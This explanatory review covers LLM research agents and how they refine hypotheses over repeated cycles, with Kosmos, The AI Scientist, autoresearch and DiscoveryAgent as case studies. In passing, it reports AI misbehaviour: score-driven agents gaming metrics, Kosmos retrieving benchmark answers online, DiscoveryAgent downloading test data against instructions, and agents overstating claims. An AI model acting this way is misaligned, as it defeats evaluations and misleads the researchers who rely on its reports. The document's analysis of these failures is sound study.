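# How LLM research agents refine hypotheses over repeated cycles

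## What a research loop is and where it came from

A research loop is a repeated sequence of proposing a hypothesis, gathering evidence on it, updating the hypothesis, and choosing the next task. Each pass is a cycle. Scientists have worked in such loops for centuries, and engineers have tried to automate parts of this work since the 1960s. The newest attempts are agents built on large language models.

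A language model is a program that continues text. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its training as learning the probability of each new token (a word or a fragment of one) given the tokens before it. The model can write about an experiment but cannot run one on its own. It becomes an agent when someone wraps it in a second program, called a scaffold or harness, which scans the model's output for tool calls. These are requests in an agreed format, such as to run a script or search for certain words. The scaffold carries out each request, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. A rollout is one run of an agent on one assigned task, from its instructions to its final output. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) adds that in a research agent, the system rather than a person must select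 the next action within at least one stage of the research.

The context window is the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once, and tool results fill it quickly. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), where coding agents build medical models, tells the agent to send all training output to a file rather than "let output flood your context", and then to search that file for the one number that matters. If the history still outgrows the window, the scaffold can replace it with a summary so that work can continue. This process, called compaction, loses any information the summary leaves out.

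An investigation that spans many rollouts therefore needs a record outside any single context window. That record is the research state. (Kosmos, a research agent that combines data analysis with literature search, calls it a "world model", a term that elsewhere means a learned simulator.)

### The loop in notation

Write S_t for the research state at the start of cycle t. It holds the question Q, the current hypotheses H_t and the evidence so far, E_t. One cycle then looks like this:

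```
S_t     = (Q, H_t, E_t)
a_t     = Choose(S_t)         the agent picks one or more tasks
e_t     = Run(a_t)            rollouts carry them out and return evidence
S_(t+1) = Update(S_t, e_t)    the agent writes the next research state
```

Suppose the question Q is which yeast gene codes for a certain enzyme. H_t is the list of candidate genes, and E_t is the set of growth measurements so far. The task a_t is to grow a strain that lacks one of the candidates, and e_t is that strain's growth curve. S_(t+1) is the old record with the curve added and the list of candidates revised.

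Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, use nearly the same scheme and stress that Update is an act of belief revision. Any scaffold can add e_t to E_t by appending a line to a file, but changing H_t because of e_t takes judgement. They describe an agent that summarises paper after paper while H_(t+1) stays roughly equal to H_t whatever the evidence.

### Improving a score and seeking an explanation

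Some research loops aim to improve a score, such as a program's speed or a model's prediction error. Others aim to explain why something happens. The notation covers both, but Update works differently in each. In a score-improving loop, it can be as simple as comparing a new number with an old one. In an explanation-seeking loop, it takes an argument to connect the evidence to a hypothesis, and one result may fit several hypotheses equally well. Wang and colleagues describe the difference in terms of feedback. A coding agent gets a pass or fail for each test right after an edit, while a research agent gets feedback that is "sparse and high-latency" because the evidence for or against a scientific claim builds up over many steps.

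The two kinds also fail in different ways. When a loop is guided by a score, the agent may raise the score in a way that defeats its purpose, so builders take precautions. In *TDAD* (2026), where an agent improves a tool for AI programmers, the evaluation script is read-only and has a checksum that would expose tampering. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) instruct their agent not to write the test answers into its models. The score may also rise legitimately but by smaller and smaller steps. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) attributes this to the metric itself, which grades a change after the fact but gives no guidance on which direction to try next, so the loop tends towards local refinements of the best version so far.

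An explanation-seeking loop may have no such number, and its failures are harder to see. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that sets out to study the theoretical limits of language-model reasoning but, through steps that each look reasonable, ends up studying benchmarks for prompt-writing. Another agent keeps retrieving the same cluster of papers that cite one another, and favors those that agree with its hypothesis. Their position paper argues from control theory, so it identifies failures to look for but does not measure how often they occur.

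Ding and colleagues make a related distinction in their survey of systems up to June 2026. They call a loop validated only if a physical measurement or independent checker outside the system determines whether a result revises the next hypothesis. If an internal metric determines this, they call the loop mechanical. Of the 24 runnable systems they coded, nine reached their closed-loop level. Seven of the nine were mechanical, and an eighth was supported only by its developers' claims, with no evidence of how the feedback worked. The only validated one was CAMEO, a materials-science platform from 2020 that contained no language model. ChatBattery, a newer system, came close, but its laboratory synthesis confirmed a final candidate and did not guide the earlier cycles.

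These counts are rough. A second coder, who read just the abstracts, agreed with the first on the level of autonomy for only five of ten sampled systems. The survey also concentrates on machine-learning research, where physical checks are rarely available. Still, some miscoding would not reverse a seven-to-one split.

### Autoresearch, the minimal case

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy published *autoresearch*, a minimal working version of a score-improving loop. *autoresearch* gives the agent three files and a small language model to train. The first file prepares the data and computes the score, and nobody edits it. The second contains the model and its training code, and the agent may change anything in it. The human writes the third, which contains plain-text instructions.

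The agent edits the training code, trains for exactly five minutes on a single graphics processor, and reads off the validation bits per byte. This measures how many bits the trained model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text kept apart for evaluation; lower is better. If the number has improved, the edit stays. If not, the agent discards it and tries something else. Write c_t for the current code, c' for the edited version and L for the score:

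```
c_(t+1) = c'     if L(c') < L(c_t)
c_(t+1) = c_t    otherwise
```

Because every run trains for five minutes, runs are comparable whatever the agent changes, and the agent can do about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. The results also depend on the machine, since a faster processor fits more training into the same time. The agent keeps only changes that help immediately, which makes this a greedy search, a method with its own drawbacks.

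The research state here is the current code plus a log. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the pattern in seven steps, one of which is to record the hypothesis, the result and the reasoning for each experiment. The log matters because rejected edits are removed from the code. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) reuses the loop to study cooperation in simulated games. Its agent sees every past edit, along with the edit's score and whether it was kept, but each new edit starts from the best version. The hypotheses in such a log are mostly guesses that a given change will help, and the loop can continue without an explanation of why a change worked.

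Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of just under 3%. The same 20 changes also cut the time to train a larger model by 11%, so their benefit was not limited to the small model used in the experiments. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, wrote that 37 overnight experiments on company data brought a 19% gain, though this is one executive's post about internal data.

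Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of automating the search for good model designs and settings. Both methods run repeated experiments and score the results. AutoML systems tend to generate proposals through random variation or evolutionary algorithms, whereas Karpathy's agent writes arbitrary code, looks things up online and draws on its earlier results. He called the older architecture searches "totally useless by comparison".

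In *TDAD*, such a loop accepted four changes over 15 iterations, and the share of programming tasks solved by the tool it was improving rose from 12% to 60%. The first change, which cut the tool's instructions from 107 lines to 20, had the largest effect. The gains had mostly stopped by the fifth iteration. Each evaluation used only 5 to 25 tasks, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

### From DENDRAL to The AI Scientist

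The effort to automate discovery began with chemistry. From the mid-1960s, a Stanford group including Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum developed DENDRAL, which worked out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of its fragments. It searched through possible structures, using chemical knowledge to narrow the search. A sequel, Meta-DENDRAL, inferred new rules for DENDRAL from known structures and their spectra. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, continues the history with BACON, which rediscovered the form of known laws by finding equations that fit numerical data. These programs reasoned about data that people gave them and could not order experiments to resolve uncertainty. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* that most discovery programs still did not feed their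 results back into their own models.

*Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* dates the design of Adam, a robot scientist for yeast genetics, to 2004 and its discoveries to 2009. Adam looked for enzymes that yeast must have but whose genes nobody had identified. It used a logical model of yeast metabolism. For each missing enzyme, it searched other organisms for genes that make the enzyme and proposed the most similar yeast genes as candidates. It then deduced which nutrients should affect the growth of a strain without each candidate gene. Robots grew the strains, software analysed the growth curves, and the results went back into the model.

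Sparkes and colleagues report that Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. Manual experiments verified three of its conclusions and a literature search supported six more. One conclusion was wrong, in an instructive way. Adam predicted that a gene called YIL033C makes the enzyme glutaminase, and the growth tests agreed. But the gene also codes for part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could produce the same growth pattern, and Adam's model had no means of representing that kind of regulation. The rival explanation could never enter H_t, so no growth curve could count in its favour. (Some evidence suggests that the gene does both jobs.)

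Eve, a robot that looked for drugs, followed in 2015. It used the results so far to predict which compounds to test next, rather than testing every compound in a library. *Genesis* (2024), from the same research group, describes Eve's main discovery as the finding that triclosan, an antimicrobial found in toothpaste, blocks an enzyme of malaria parasites. The division between explaining and scoring is older than language models. King, who led the work on both robots, regards Adam as the ancestor of AI scientists, because it tested competing hypotheses, and Eve as the ancestor of self-driving laboratories, because it optimised a search.

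In 2024 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and its academic partners introduced The AI Scientist, which used language models for every stage of a machine-learning study at about $15 a paper, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). Lu and colleagues described it in full in *Nature* in March 2026. The system first builds an archive of ideas, scores each for interest, novelty and feasibility, and discards those too close to published work. It then plans up to five experiments for a chosen idea and runs them in order, fixing its code when a run crashes. After each experiment it writes notes in a journal, which serves as its research state and informs the next steps. Finally, it writes the paper, and an automated reviewer grades it.

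A later version needs no starting code from humans and replaces the fixed order with a tree of experiments, several of which run in parallel. It works through four stages, from a first prototype to ablations, which remove one component at a time to measure what each contributes. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising experiment as the starting point for the next. Ding and colleagues class both versions as mechanical. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) observes that when so much of the research procedure is written into the harness, the harness's contribution is hard to separate from the agent's ability.

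In the best-known test of the system, Lu and colleagues sent three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the researchers had picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Sakana AI describes the paper as having passed "a rigorous human peer-review process", but the researchers judged that none of the three would have met the main conference's standard.

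They also found that papers score higher with newer language models and with more experiments per paper. Those scores come from the automated reviewer, which matches humans on balanced accuracy but is lenient. It accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, while human reviewers accepted 17% of the rejected papers in a different set. A lenient reviewer can still rank papers, so the trend may well be real, but the scores are weaker evidence that any given paper is sound.

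### Use at the end of 2026

Surveys count systems, not users, so we have to judge the spread of research loops by the fields where they appear. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* finds that The AI Scientist has "dozens of domain-specific descendants" in fields including mathematics and physics, and describes one system that develops an AI model from end to end. *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a review by Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) published on 4 December, reports rapid progress across many domains but finds the literature still too fragmented to show how the work is connected.

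Autoresearch spread fastest, and within about six months of its release, researchers were using loops of the same form to build clinical models and to speed up scientific software on graphics processors. At Microsoft Research, Singh and colleagues had agents invent statistical models that other agents can easily read. Their runs typically lasted 50 to 200 iterations, and the only memory was a table of names, ideas and scores. The results held on datasets and tests that were not used in the loop, and giving the new models to four data-analysis agents raised their benchmark scores by 8% to 73%.

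In September 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) announced that a group at Chalmers University of Technology had refitted Eve with language models and automated reasoning. The updated system proposes questions about yeast, recommends experiments and uses the results to refine its understanding. Ding and colleagues found no language-model system for their validated class, but their search closed before this one appeared, and it looks like a candidate.

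Cost is no longer much of a barrier for work done entirely on a computer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a cost of about $2.33 per paper for Agent Laboratory, a 2025 system that its makers designed to assist human researchers. It also warns that papers from such systems look impressive but are "often not error-free". People still take part in 21 of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, for instance by choosing the topic, supplying a template or approving each step.

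## How literature search and data analysis feed the next cycle

An agent that works only on a computer can get evidence from published papers and datasets. Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in November 2025, uses both, and its findings in one cycle shape what it looks up or calculates in the next. Outside researchers have since tested it, which gives some idea of how reliable its findings are.

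### One Kosmos cycle

A scientist starts Kosmos (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) with a research objective, a dataset of up to about 5 gigabytes and a description of the data. Kosmos then proposes up to ten tasks and gives each one to its own rollout, with all the rollouts working in parallel. Some search for papers and read them, while others write and run analysis code in a notebook, a file that keeps code together with its output. Kosmos then writes a summary of each result into the research state. To begin the next cycle, it queries the research state and proposes new tasks.

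An average run has 166 data-analysis rollouts and 36 literature rollouts, which together write 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. A run can last up to 12 hours. The company's announcement, *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025), puts the total at tens of millions of tokens, so later rollouts rely on the summaries.

Kosmos stops when it judges that it has met the objective, then writes three or four reports. Each statement in a report cites either a notebook or a paper. Describing a single discovery typically takes about 25 claims, based on eight or nine rollouts.

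Mitchener and colleagues explain the research state less than any other part of Kosmos. They call it "structured" and credit it with keeping some 200 rollouts on one objective, but they do not give the format of an entry, say what Kosmos should do when a new summary contradicts an old one, or explain how it chooses ten tasks from all those it could propose. In the notation of the previous section, both Choose and Update are undisclosed. The paper also has no ablation in which Kosmos runs without the research state, so the state's importance is a reasonable inference from the design but has not been measured.

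People supply some of Kosmos's corrections between runs. For a study of solar cells, scientists warned Kosmos in their instructions that it had earlier miscalculated a measure called the fill factor, and told it to trust the values in a supplied table. They could not make such a correction during a run because the version in the paper did not let them intervene between cycles.

### The brain-cooling run

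One of the seven discoveries in the paper shows how a hypothesis develops over several cycles. A research group had switched on certain temperature-regulating neurons in mice, which put the animals into a cool, torpor-like state. Six mice cooled, five had the same neurons switched on but stayed in a warm enclosure, and six served as controls. Only the mice that cooled had smaller brain injuries. Kosmos received measurements of small molecules in the brains of these 17 mice and had to find metabolic changes that might explain the protection. The group had analysed the same data but had not published its results.

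Kosmos first checked the data and compared the groups. It then ran a pathway analysis, which tests whether the molecules that changed belong to the same biochemical pathway more often than expected by chance. Nucleotide metabolism ranked highest. Nucleotides are the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and some also carry energy in the cell.

Because of that result, the next tasks focused on nucleotides. Kosmos found that the precursors had mostly fallen while the finished products had risen. Cells would show this pattern if they were recycling used parts into new nucleotides, a process called salvage. Meanwhile, a literature rollout found papers describing salvage as an energy-saving response to cold and to lack of oxygen. These papers made the hypothesis more plausible but could not show that salvage had happened in these mice.

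Kosmos then tested a rival explanation, that the cells were making more nucleotides from scratch. It predicted that, if so, the products of that process would be correlated with its raw materials. It found no strong correlations, so it ruled out this explanation and chose salvage as the explanation instead.

This was a sensible test, but the data could not settle the question. The dataset contains the amount of each molecule at one moment, 30 minutes after the neurons were switched on, whereas the activity of a pathway is a rate. The amount of a substance can stay the same while a lot of it is being made and used up, just as the water in a bath can stay level with both the tap and the drain open. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion about the rival is not definitive for this reason. With so few mice, a moderate correlation could also easily go undetected. Measurements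 over time would help, but Kosmos cannot order an experiment, so more cycles would only have given it more analyses of the same 17 brains.

Kosmos and the human team reached the same conclusion. Their lists of the top 15 molecules had nine in common, and their estimates of how much the top molecules had changed were almost identical (R² = 0.998). This is good evidence that Kosmos analysed the data competently, but because both analyses used the same animals, it is not independent evidence that salvage protects the brain.

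Negative results can also produce the next hypothesis. In another run, Kosmos studied why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region that Alzheimer's disease affects early, are so vulnerable in old age. It found that these neurons lose activity with age in *Atp10a*, a gene that codes for a flippase, a protein that keeps certain fatty molecules on the inner side of the cell's membrane. Kosmos tested whether other flippases made up for the loss, but found that nine more had also declined. It then proposed the broader hypothesis that, without flippases, one of these fatty molecules reaches the outer surface, where it signals immune cells to eat the neuron. In the next analysis, it found that genes involved in eating other cells had become more active in the brain's immune cells.

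A second mouse dataset showed the same changes, but smaller, and four of five repeat analyses of human data agreed. All this evidence concerns gene activity. Nobody had yet observed immune cells removing the neurons this way, and the company said it was testing the idea in the laboratory.

### How accurate the reports are

Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists with relevant expertise to check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, but accuracy varied by type of statement. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

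| Type of statement | How the scientists checked it | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analysed the data themselves | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | Searched for support in published work | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation | Judged whether it followed from the report's other findings | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

The figure for interpretation is the most worrying, but it comes from only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The test was lenient in one respect, because the scientists were told to assume that the findings behind each interpretation were correct. Even so, they often judged that Kosmos had drawn a poor conclusion from those findings.

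In the brain-cooling data, Kosmos found that a certain type of fat made up 31.0% of a class of membrane molecules in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm ones. It suggested that this "modest yet coherent" shift might help to preserve the membranes. The scientist who checked this interpretation rejected it, doubting that such a small difference meant anything, especially as the control mice fell in between. In one case of a more basic error, Kosmos apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice and reported a strong correlation where the scientist found a weak one that was not statistically significant.

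These error rates matter for the loop as well as for the reader, because Kosmos has to interpret what it has found so far to decide what to do next, and it was least reliable at interpretation. However, the evaluation covered only the final reports, so the accuracy of the summaries in the research state is unknown. Mitchener and colleagues also point out that the evaluation did not test whether Kosmos had chosen worthwhile analyses. They found that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and to confuse statistical significance with scientific value.

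Provenance makes a claim easier to check, but an expert still has to spend time checking it. At the average error rate, about five of the 25 claims behind a discovery would be wrong, and the report does not mark which ones.

### What later cycles add

Mitchener and colleagues had academic groups evaluate Kosmos's output at cycles 5, 10 and 20 to find out whether longer runs are more useful. Seven scientists estimated that the findings from 20 cycles would have taken them 6.14 months on average (standard deviation 2.49 months). The number of findings they considered valuable rose with the number of cycles, and Mitchener and colleagues describe this growth as linear.

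Even with linear growth, later cycles contributed less than early ones. The estimated research time roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, while the number of cycles quadrupled. On those figures, the first five cycles contributed about as much as the next fifteen combined, so a later cycle contributed about a third as much as an early one.

The estimates also lack a control, because no group did the work without Kosmos. Each group was instead asked in the questionnaire to imagine that it had received the data on 1 January and to say how long its usual work without AI would take to produce similar findings. Several evaluators had also supplied the datasets and co-authored the paper. Rodriques and Hinks say that the evaluation of the shorter runs was blinded, which should have reduced bias in the comparison between cycles but does not make up for the missing control.

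Rodriques and Hinks themselves call human estimates of time saved "intrinsically suspect", and offer two other reasons to believe that a Kosmos run does months of work. First, three of the seven discoveries repeated earlier human findings that had each taken about four months, though they concede that they don't know how much of that time the scientists spent on the finding itself. Second, they calculate that an average run would take a scientist 4.1 months, assuming 15 minutes to read each paper and two hours to do each analysis. This calculation measures how much work Kosmos did but not how useful it was, because an analysis that finds a meaningless correlation counts as much as one that leads to a discovery.

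The longest run in the paper suggests that extra cycles can make the result worse. Kosmos studied proteins in neurons from people with Alzheimer's disease for 35 cycles and produced reports after cycles 8 and 35. The researchers found that the discoveries from cycle 8 formed a more cohesive story. They rewrote the titles and summaries based on that report, then had Kosmos generate a final report from these and the results of all 35 cycles. The published discovery therefore depended on people comparing the two earlier reports.

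This was a single run, and cohesion is a matter of judgement, but the result fits the company's general experience. Rodriques and Hinks write that longer runs are more likely to go down "a rabbit hole", chasing false correlations or other unpromising leads. They expect the value of a run to eventually start falling as it gets longer. The company often runs Kosmos several times on the same objective to sample different lines of research, and separate runs do not always make the same discoveries.

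### Independent tests of Kosmos

Within weeks of the release, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) published the first outside check, *When AI Does Science*, which examined three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced about the effects of radiation on cells and patients. They rebuilt each analysis and compared the result with those from randomly chosen genes. The comparison is useful because the expression levels of many genes rise and fall together, so a correlation that looks impressive may be ordinary for the dataset.

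Kosmos had its clearest success with the gene *CDO1*. In 16 breast cancer cell lines, *CDO1* activity before radiation predicted how strongly a group of other genes would respond (r = 0.70), and only 0.39% of random genes were equally good predictors. This result is less surprising if Kosmos found *CDO1* by searching through thousands of genes. Kosmos had also named a second gene, *OGT*, as a predictor of a different response, but about a third of random genes predicted that response equally well.

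A 12-gene set meant to predict the return of prostate cancer gave mixed results. It ranked patients by risk better than 98.3% of random gene sets did. But its ranking score was a modest 0.613, where guessing gives 0.5, and 37% of the random sets had at least as large an effect on the estimated risk.

The last hypothesis failed. Kosmos had claimed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would show a stronger response from p53, a protein that helps control what a cell does after DNA damage. Nusrat and Nusrat found a weak correlation in the opposite direction, and 76% of random gene sets produced one at least as strong. They call the hypothesis refuted, which goes too far because the data covered only four cell lines. With four points, even a perfect rank correlation has a p-value of 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The dataset could hardly have supported or refuted the claim,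 so Kosmos should not have presented it as a finding.

Nusrat and Nusrat count one success, one uncertain result and one failure. If *OGT* is counted separately, two of the four claims failed. The sample is too small to estimate an error rate. The tests also reused the data that Kosmos had analysed, so even *CDO1* still needs confirmation in new data.

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison that included Kosmos and their own rival system. They gave several agents about 33,000 labelled records of stars whose brightness varies and asked them to build a program that sorts such stars into seven classes. On stars the agents had not seen, Kosmos's program reached a balanced accuracy (which gives each class equal weight) of 85.1% and DiscoveryAgent's reached 86.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A program based on features designed by experts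 scored 83.6%. Kosmos can evidently do competent work on a problem with a clear score, even though its makers intended it for open-ended questions.

Queen and colleagues had to exclude Kosmos from a second test, on the effects of protein mutations, because it had retrieved the benchmark's answers from the internet. Access to outside information puts the evaluation of any research loop at risk. DiscoveryAgent also downloaded test data during its autonomous run, despite instructions not to. Its developers restored a copy saved before the download, blocked the source and let the run continue.

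They also tested how easily another AI model could check the agents' reports. They altered 25 of 50 claims from each agent's report on the stars and asked the model to find the altered ones using the agent's records. It did best with DiscoveryAgent's records and worse with those from Kosmos. One altered claim gave the share of stars with data in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six checks of the Kosmos records caught this, because the correct number was in a separate file that the dataset summary pointed to. The designers of the test had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the example shows that a claim can have provenance and still be hard to verify.

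### Loops that wait for the laboratory

Kosmos can repeat an analysis in minutes or hours. A laboratory experiment takes much longer, but it can provide evidence that no existing dataset contains. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where an agent can try huge numbers of answers because each one takes little compute to check. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and usually answers only part of the question. The review describes the evidence for complete loops, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as "still often anecdotal".

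Robin, the predecessor of Kosmos, belongs to this slower kind of research. FutureHouse, the organisation that spun out Edison Scientific, built it mainly to find new treatments. Robin alternates between literature search and data analysis, but its agents share less information than those in Kosmos, and it writes about a tenth as much code. Its developers stress that its hypotheses still need pre-clinical and clinical tests, according to Clinical Laboratory International, a trade magazine. The magazine also cites a commentary by a scientist named Elemento, who observed that the validated hypotheses from Robin and from Google's Co-Scientist largely recombine facts already in the literature, such as known drug mechanisms. One would expect this from systems that start by reading papers, but an untested combination of known facts may still turn out to be a treatment.

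The updated Eve system at Chalmers automates more of the experimental work. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) started with a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast. A program searched these for logical patterns, such as a set of genes whose loss makes cells sensitive to lithium. A statistical model then linked the patterns to measured levels of amino acids inside the cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, most about how an amino acid affects the cell's resistance to some form of stress.

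Language models were first used at this stage, to design an experiment for each selected hypothesis and turn the design into instructions for the laboratory machines. Robots grew the yeast, and instruments recorded its growth and its chemical contents. People still prepared solutions, moved some plates and files between machines, and reviewed the experiments for safety.

The system had predicted that the amino acid glutamate would make yeast less resistant to formic acid, but the experiment found the opposite. Alanine, the intended negative control, had an even larger protective effect. A new statistical analysis of the chemical measurements then ranked substances by how well they predicted growth under formic acid. The system tested aminoadipate, the highest-ranked substance that the laboratory had in stock. Aminoadipate partly restored growth, by about 7% for each additional millimole per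 litre.

Here a physical measurement changed the next hypothesis, which is what Ding and colleagues require of a validated loop. But the evidence for the new hypothesis is weaker than it first appears. Aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast, which makes their combined effect hard to interpret. The hypothesis also held that more aminoadipate inside the cell leads to more resistance. The predicted benefit appeared, but the paper's summary of results lists the amount inside the cell as falling.

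Past results can also help a laboratory decide which new experiments to run. Another hypothesis was that the amino acid proline makes yeast less resistant to formic acid. Before running a test, the system searched its database and found that proline had been the negative control in the aminoadipate experiment. Those data showed no loss of resistance, so the laboratory could give the hypothesis a low priority. A searchable record of past results, including failures, is very useful when each test is slow.

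The effect on resistance was in the predicted direction for three of the nine hypotheses. The failures were still informative, and one of them led to aminoadipate. The paper documents only one refinement of the kind that Wik describes, and a statistical model rather than a language model selected the new hypothesis. This shows that the loop can be completed once, but whether it can improve a hypothesis over many cycles is still an open question.

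### Loops that wait for a person

DiscoveryAgent, built mainly at Stanford University, can run on its own or pause after each cycle so that a scientist can decide what to investigate next. Within a cycle, a language model called the director assigns one task at a time and reads the result before choosing the next. This is slower than running tasks in parallel, as Kosmos does, but the director can base each analysis on the previous result. The usual limit is 10 or 25 tasks per cycle. When a cycle ends, DiscoveryAgent clears the director's conversation and begins the next cycle with an accumulated report of its findings.

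Before the first cycle, DiscoveryAgent writes a background report from published work or summarises papers that a scientist has chosen. After that it mostly analyses data. In three case studies, 87.5% to 94.6% of the tasks that could be classified involved running code. The first cycle or cycles can also be exploratory, in which case the director has no hypothesis and looks for patterns in the dataset, so that later hypotheses can start from the data as well as from the literature. An automatic reviewer, which normally criticises the work, stays off during this stage.

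When a person is steering, DiscoveryAgent ends a cycle by proposing several hypotheses, each with a justification and a plan. The scientist can accept one, edit it, ask for others or write a new one. In one case study, a computational biologist used this process to study genes linked to autoimmune disease. The data came from experiments that had turned down genes in immune cells one by one and recorded which other genes responded. In cycle 2, the agent found that the genes most likely to cause disease did not influence more genes than their neighbours on the chromosome did. In cycle 3, it found that they did influence more genes than the average gene does. By cycle 5, the hypothesis had narrowed to the idea that disease genes tend to be "relay genes", which both respond to many genes and influence many others. The odds of a link to autoimmune disease were 2.9 times as high for relay genes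 as for other genes. This ratio fell to 2.4 in a later check that used a fixed list of disease genes.

That check did not confirm everything. In cycle 3, DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes beginning with *CD* as related. This grouping makes no biological sense, and it undermined that cycle's conclusion. The scientist discovered the mistake only in a review after the run, when later cycles had already built on the record. The relay-gene result held up because the researchers retested it separately.

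In a study of home insurance, the agent kept trying to establish what had caused a pattern when the economist using it wanted only to describe it. The economist had to correct this between cycles. Kosmos users could not make such corrections until the whole run was over.

It is hard to say how much steering by a scientist improves results. Queen and colleagues compared steered and autonomous versions of DiscoveryAgent on the protein task, where the score was the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations. The steered version scored 0.551 and the autonomous one 0.531. The difference was statistically significant, but the developers accept that steering may not account for all of it, because the steered version also used a stronger language model to write its code in most cycles and the two had different budgets. The autonomous version did no better than an ordinary coding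 agent that was repeatedly told to continue, which scored 0.530.

A person can steer an agent well only if they understand what it has done. To test this, the developers put 36 errors into a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's runs and gave eight people an hour to find them. Four people had only the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four could also question an AI model with access to the full record of the run, and found an average of 3.5. These averages are imprecise because the groups were so small. The first group was also forbidden to use any AI tools, so the test doesn't show how much of the difference came from the record and how much from having an AI search it. Even the second group missed about 90% of the errors, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on a scientist to catch mistakes between cycles.

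## Whether agents revise hypotheses when evidence contradicts them

If human reviewers miss most of the errors in a run, as they did with DiscoveryAgent, it matters a lot whether the agent corrects itself when evidence contradicts its hypothesis.

### The Corral experiments

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in Corral, a set of test environments covering eight scientific domains. Four are workflows, in which the agent has to carry out a known method: simulating molecules, building a model of a catalyst's surface, training a program to predict material properties, and operating an atomic force microscope. Three require hypotheses: working out a molecule's structure from its spectra (the problem DENDRAL worked on), identifying metal ions in a solution, and inferring the layout of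 a hidden resistor network. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls between the two groups.

In the ion task, the agent can add reagents, filter out solids, measure acidity and hold a sample in a flame. A simulator computes the resulting colours and precipitates from thermodynamic data. The sample is limited, so the agent has to choose tests that distinguish between the remaining candidates. The easiest level has three to five common ions, and the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react similarly.

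The study tested three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), each with two scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text. In structured tool calling, it returns each call in a separate machine-readable format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in most domains. It scored 100% on surface construction with either scaffold, but on the ion task its ReAct score fell from 60% at the easiest level to 28% at the hardest. GPT-4o scored 6% at the easiest level of the ion task and zero at the hardest.

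To study the reasoning behind these scores, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in 626 of the ReAct runs as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment to an answer. The model then linked related steps, such as a hypothesis and its test, or an old hypothesis and its revised version. A program searched the resulting graphs for patterns.

| Share of runs in which... | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
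|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent left some evidence unused | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| the agent made a claim and did not test it | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| contrary evidence led to a revised hypothesis | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| the agent never updated a hypothesis | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| several independent tests addressed one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

(The paper's appendix also gives revision rates of 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o in its text. These conflict with its own table, which fits the overall figures better.)

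Agents left evidence unused in 82% of workflow runs, 66% of synthesis-planning runs and 60% of hypothesis-driven runs. No more than 10% of runs in any type of domain contained several independent tests of one hypothesis. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents reason in much the same way whatever the task, and that this is adequate for following a procedure but not for investigating something unknown.

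### What the percentages measure

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that the 68% is the share of runs in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. An agent that received 20 results and had a 5% chance of ignoring each one would ignore at least one in 64% of runs (1 − 0.95²⁰), even though it would use 95% of its evidence. This may be why Claude, the strongest model and the one that made the most tool calls, did worse on this measure than GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest.

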